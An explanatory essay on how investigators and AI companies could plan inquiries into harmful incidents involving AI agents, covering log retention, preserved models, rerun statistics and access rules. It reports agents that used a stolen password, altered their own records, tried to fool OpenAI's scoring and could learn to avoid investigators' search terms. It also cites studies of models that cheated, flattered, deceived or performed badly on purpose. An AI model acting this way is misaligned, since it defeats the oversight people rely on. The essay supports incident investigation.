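
Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying their agents keep:

- everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including its reasoning, with times and version numbers
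- settings needed to repeat a run, such as the random seed, a number that makes the same random choices come up again
- a log of changes to the model's training and software
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, and any errors

Change logs are useful because changes that look harmless individually can cause trouble together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company thought the cause might have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

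Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as documented safeguards and who had to approve changes. These can show whether a poor decision by staff contributed to the incident.

The July attack suggests that companies should also write logs as events happen, to a system that the agents cannot reach. Most of the transcripts that METR received were missing a little of the agent's activity, apparently in part because the agents' working environments had been reset. Some agents had also altered their own records.

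Keeping all this creates privacy and security risks, because transcripts can contain customers' messages, passwords and working instructions for an attack. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a limited period, and extending that period if an investigation begins or if the agent does risky work such as making purchases. When they wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing.

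A plan can reduce the risks without deleting everything early. Companies can keep transcripts of internal tests, such as those the July attack came from, for longer because they usually contain little customer data. Investigators could examine customers' records on the company's premises and take away only checked results, much as OpenSAFELY's users do. If a company has agreed not to store a customer's data, an incident may be impossible to reconstruct. Ezell and colleagues would limit who qualifies for these agreements, which seems better than abolishing them.

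### Why the model must stay available

Even complete transcripts cannot show what an agent would have done under different conditions. Investigators need to run the same version of the model again, often many times. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a behaviour appears in one run in 1,000, investigators need about 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They need far more to find out what affects it. The last column below shows how many runs they need under each of two conditions to detect, with 80% power, that one of them halves the rate. It uses the formula from the invented drug trial.

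| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Runs per condition to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 430 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 470,000 |

A company that retires the model after a few dozen reruns may never reproduce a rare behaviour, let alone explain it. Testing a newer version does not solve this, because further training may have changed the behaviour.

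Investigators can save many runs by restarting the agent partway through, as Anthropic's researchers did in September. Suppose that one run in 500 reaches a point where the agent finds a stolen password, and that half of the agents that find it use it. For a 95% chance of seeing an agent use the password, investigators need 2,995 runs from the beginning but only five from the discovery. To detect a change that halves the share of agents using it, they need about 55 runs per condition from the discovery instead of 47,000 from the beginning. But they cannot use these shorter runs to measure how often agents find the password. The company also has to preserve a copy of the environment at the moment of discovery, as well as the model.

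The company may have good reason to shut down a model that has just attacked someone. It can withdraw the model from ordinary use and still keep a sealed copy that authorised investigators can run on an isolated system.

### Access, methods and resources

In July METR asked for access to the models, transcripts, staff and training data. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. These tests may require retraining a model, so a plan should reserve them for the most serious cases. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators access on the company's premises or through an interface that lets them look inside the model.

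Researchers have begun to test methods for working out an agent's motives. *Model Incrimination* describes a procedure in which investigators read the agent's written reasoning for possible explanations, then change its environment to test them. Because nobody knows the true motive, they look for agreement between independent experiments. *Why did my model do that?* reports practice investigations of models that cheated, reported wrongdoing, deceived people about sabotaged tests or deliberately performed badly.

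*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model has harmful aims, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. But in September, Anthropic's reruns undermined the benign explanation it had given in July. A plan should therefore require investigators to test both benign explanations and the possibility of harmful aims before the company announces either as the cause.

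The plan also needs to specify who analyses the transcripts. In August, METR relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum post of METR's report, asked whether METR could have used other developers' models, including downloadable ones. A downloadable model is a sensible choice for a second opinion because investigators can run it on the company's own computers without sending transcripts to a competitor.

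Staff and computing are the least developed part of these proposals. Embedded teams provide some staff, but a large incident could need more people at short notice. METR used about $400,000 of computing in August without rerunning the main model. Testing whether one change halves a behaviour that appears in one run in 1,000 would cost another $470,000 at $5 a run. Long runs like those in July would cost far more. A shared fund could cover these costs so that investigators don't have to rely on the company to pay them.

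### Publication and rehearsal

Investigators and companies also need to agree on what the public will learn, and when. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests that by about the third day, the public may need to know whether the company has paused access, who is investigating and when to expect more news. Technical details that could help someone repeat an attack would go only to people who need them. The preliminary report would separate observations from interpretation, rank the competing explanations and record disagreements between investigators.

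Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce generally publishes security flaws in publicly available systems within 60 days of telling the developer. It decides case by case when to publish behavioural flaws, such as deception, because they may have no quick fix. A binding agreement with a developer can override the policy, so a publication deadline is dependable only if it is written into that agreement.

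Staff could test the plan with a rehearsal, planting an invented incident in the company's logs and timing how long investigators take to get access, find the relevant transcripts and rerun the model. As with the steroid trial's rehearsal, the main benefit would probably be finding faults the planners had not expected.

| Part of the plan | Proposed by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
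| Activation trigger | *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* | Legal thresholds in use for notifying governments; automatic outside inquiries only proposed |
| Standard questions | METR | Partly used at OpenAI |
| Records | Ezell and colleagues, Sidhu and colleagues | Companies keep logs; common rules only proposed |
| Preserved model | METR, Ezell and colleagues | Used in Anthropic's own inquiry; no common rule |
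| Access and interviews | METR, Ezell and colleagues | In use under separate agreements |
| Analysis methods | *Model Incrimination* | In use, still under development |
| Staff and computing | Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for standing teams | Teams at two companies; computing arranged case by case |
| Publication terms | AI Evaluator Forum, Transluce | In use, subject to each contract |
| Exercises | *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* | Researchers practise methods; full rehearsals with companies only proposed |

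### An invented incident

Suppose a company's AI agents have been using a stolen password to rent computers elsewhere. A monitor detects this 25 days after the first rental. The company normally deletes transcripts after 30 days. Without a plan, it takes 16 days to bring in outsiders, the same as the gap between the end of the July attack and METR's arrival at OpenAI.

| Day | With the plan | Without the plan |
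|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff stop deletion, save the model and its environment, and alert embedded evaluators | Engineers cancel the password and rebuild the system, erasing its temporary files |
| 3 | The company announces that it has paused the model and who is investigating | The company blames a faulty setting |
| 5 | Evaluators trace a random sample of rentals to the agents responsible | Automatic deletion reaches the first relevant transcripts |
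| 10 | Evaluators rerun agents from the moment they found the password | The company replaces the model and deletes the old version |
| 16 | Evaluators publish the basic facts | Investigators arrive; the records of the first 11 days are gone |
| 30 | Evaluators report which conditions changed the behaviour and continue searching the training data | Investigators have a partial account and no model to test |

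The plan speeds up the first report, but it makes a bigger difference to what investigators can find out by day 30. To keep the whole record, the company must store transcripts for at least as long as it takes to notice an incident and stop deletion. That takes 25 days with the plan and 41 without it. If the monitor had taken 35 days to notice, the company would have lost the first five days of transcripts even with the plan. In a real case of slow detection, The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour in July and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the attack.

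The example may overstate the plan's value for a well-run company, whose lawyers might stop deletion as soon as they heard of a possible crime. But they would be less likely to save the test environment or think of keeping the model runnable.

### Investigators who do not need an invitation

Under a voluntary plan, the company being investigated still owns the evidence. It can refuse to activate the plan, or it can supply only the records that suit it. One commenter on METR's August report wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air accidents, and suggested legislation requiring such access for incidents above a set severity.

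NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, examine the wreckage, inspect records and compel witnesses to testify without the airline's consent. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts, but the agency directs the inquiry and publishes its own conclusions. The inquiry aims to prevent further accidents, and US law keeps the agency's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of a serious accident, but the final report often takes a year or more.

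Aviation investigators also look beyond the immediate mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe a classification with four levels: the pilot's unsafe act, the conditions behind it, poor supervision, and the organisation's practices. METR's terms in August did not allow it to investigate that far.

Investigators with legal powers still can't recover evidence that has been erased. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time. It kept only the latest two hours of sound, so it recorded over the accident. An investigator of AI incidents with the NTSB's powers would still need rules requiring evidence to be kept, and specialists who understand the models. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack that expertise. A law could instead require companies to preserve evidence and give access to qualified outside evaluators,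 who already do this work.

Until such a law exists, a plan can make it harder for a company to withhold or alter evidence. In August, for example, METR traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, which revealed how much was missing. A company could also deposit a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its logs with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the logs that reveals nothing useful about their contents. If anyone later changed the logs, the fingerprint would no longer match, but it would not expose events that the company never logged.

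### Can a fixed plan be gamed?

A company that knows the threshold could describe a serious incident as minor, or split it into several small ones. Agents might also learn the plan from their training data. The agents in the July attack studied how OpenAI would score them and tried to fool the scoring, so some agents would probably avoid the words or actions that investigators search for.

The company's duties can be public while the search terms and test conditions stay secret. Investigators should have to answer a standard set of questions, which prevents a company from choosing what to investigate after it has seen the evidence, but they should be free to add others.

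To discourage companies from understating incidents, evaluators could review a random tenth of those classed as minor. If a company had misclassified 20 serious incidents, the review would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one of them. If the company had misclassified only one, the chance would be 10%, so employees also need a way to report misclassified incidents directly to evaluators.
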